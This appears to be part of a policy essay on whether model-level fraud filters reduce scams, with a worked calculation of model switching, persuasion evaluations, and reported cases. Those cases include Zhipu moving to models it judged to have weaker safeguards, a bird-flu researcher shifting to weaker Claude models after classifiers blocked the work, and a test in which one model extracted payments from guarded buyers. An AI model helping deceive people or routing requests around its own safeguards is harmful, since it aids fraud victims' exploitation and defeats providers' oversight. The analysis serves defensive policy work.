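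Providers already run some related tests. In OpenAI's MakeMePay, one model plays a con artist and tries to get money from another, which has supposedly just received $100. OpenAI has reported the results in system cards, the safety documents it publishes with its models. Google DeepMind has a similar test called Money Talks. Both measure how persuasive a model is, whereas Squire measured whether a model would go along with a known scam. A company could run all of these tests before a release and delay the release based on a score set in advance. Neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind is known to have delayed a model over such a score.

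### Would blocking one model reduce fraud?

Even a perfect filter on one model may prevent little fraud if scammers can use another. Suppose scammers would commit 1,000 successful frauds with one company's model. A new filter stops 800, but the scammers move 90% of those to other models, where they succeed just as often. Since 720 frauds still happen elsewhere, the filter prevents only 80. The company would record an 80% fall in fraud, but the number of victims would fall by only 8%.

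The general calculation is:

frauds prevented = frauds stopped × (1 − share that move × relative success after moving)

Sceptics can use this to argue that model attribution hardly matters for releases. If nearly every blocked scammer finds an equally good substitute, a provider that learns which model they used will know where to put a filter, but the filter won't help many victims. The result depends heavily on the last two numbers, though, and nobody has measured either for fraud.

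| Assumption | Share that move | Relative success | Still succeed elsewhere | Prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy move to an equal model | 90% | 100% | 720 | 80 |
| The new model works less well | 90% | 70% | 504 | 296 |
| Other companies block some of the movers | 50% | 100% | 400 | 400 |
| Both | 50% | 70% | 280 | 520 |

Switching models is harder for some scammers than for others. A worker who copies and pastes from a chatbot can open a different one in a minute. The owner of an automated service has to connect a new model, rewrite its instructions and check that it stays in character, perhaps while hundreds of conversations are on hold. A gang that is interrupted for a few days in the middle of a romance scam may lose the victim.

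The quality of the new model also matters, but switching models may not make the scammer worse off. In Squire's test, GPT and DeepSeek did about equally well against the easier buyers. Against the guarded buyer, GPT got no advance payments, while DeepSeek got 15 out of 30. A scammer who had to give up GPT could therefore switch to a model that is better at deceiving wary people, which would put relative success above 100%.

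Sharing findings can cut off a scammer's access to several models at once, as Anthropic tried to do when it warned the other AI companies whose models GTG-15001 was using. This helps most when a scam depends on a few large providers. It does nothing about a model that the scammers run privately, and if a filter pushes them onto one, the provider no longer gets logs of their activity. In that case the provider might prevent a few frauds but make the rest harder to trace.

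A filter can also interrupt honest customers. If the filter in the example interrupted 10,000 innocent conversations, that would be 125 interruptions for each fraud prevented in the first row of the table, but only about 19 in the last. A provider might accept 19 but not 125, even though the filter is the same in both cases.

The sceptics also leave out the provider's own responsibility. A company can reasonably refuse to let its model deceive people even if a competitor would take the business. That is a reason to apply the fraud rule to its own customers, but it doesn't justify claiming credit for preventing 800 frauds.

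### Evidence that users switch models

The clearest report of someone choosing a model for its weaker safeguards concerns Zhipu, a Chinese AI company known abroad as Z.ai. According to Anthropic, Zhipu tried to copy Fable's hacking abilities but gave up after Fable's safeguards thwarted the attempt. Its employees then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, expressly because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. They used the other company's model to solve hacking exercises and Opus mainly to grade that model's answers.

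Fable's safeguards therefore worked on Fable, but some of the activity moved to an older model from the same provider. If scammers behave the same way, they may switch to a company's previous model when it filters only its newest one, so the company would need to filter every model it still sells.

The Zhipu case is an imperfect guide to fraud. Zhipu had specialists who could compare models, and it wanted an advanced ability that few models have. Scammers can use much more ordinary models, so they should find it easier to switch. But a trafficked worker may have to use whichever chatbot the boss chose. The account also comes only from Anthropic, which has an interest in showing that its best safeguards work.

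Blocking dangerous work on stronger models can reduce harm even if users switch to weaker ones. In one biology case, a researcher planning experiments on bird flu used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Haiku 4.5 because Anthropic's classifiers blocked this kind of work on its stronger models. Anthropic estimates that the weaker models gave limited help, mainly with data analysis, ideas and study design, since neither can do expert-level biology.

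This effect probably helps less against fraud. The program that won volunteers' trust in Gressel and colleagues' experiment ran on models that are now out of date, so pushing a romance scammer from a new model to an old one may barely affect the scam.

### Why Anthropic found so little misuse of its strongest models

Apart from one case of model copying, the misuse in Anthropic's September report involved only its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The safeguards on Fable and Mythos may be deterring criminals, and Anthropic says they greatly reduce the models' ability to do harmful hacking tasks. Zhipu's retreat from Fable supports that explanation for hacking, but some other explanations fit fraud better.

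The simplest explanation is that criminals had little time to use Fable 5 or Mythos. Fable 5 came out on 9 June, so it was publicly available for less than three of the nine months that the report covers, and Mythos was never open to the public. The GTG-15001 case is no evidence of whether scammers avoid Fable, because Anthropic measured the studio's activity before Fable was available.

Suppose, for illustration, that Anthropic published 20 unrelated cases spread evenly over nine months, and that Fable accounted for 10% of all misuse in the last three months. On average, one case in 30 would involve Fable. There would be about a 51% chance that none of the 20 did, so finding none would be unsurprising even if criminals were using Fable regularly.

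Scammers may also have had no reason to want a stronger model, particularly if it costs more. In that case, the absence of fraud on Fable would be due to scammers' needs and would not show how good its safeguards are.

How Anthropic handled requests could also have affected the count. In June, Fortune reported that the company was changing its approach after criticism for quietly downgrading certain requests sent to Fable. If a weaker model answered those requests, Anthropic may have recorded any misuse attempts among them under that model.

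Finally, investigations take time, so a report published in September might not cover misuse of Fable in July. However, Anthropic's 30-day retention rule for its strongest models should make misuse of Fable easier to find.

A fair comparison of the models would require the number of confirmed fraud cases per million conversations with each model, over the same months and with similar effort spent looking for fraud. Anthropic could estimate this because its logs record which model handled each request.
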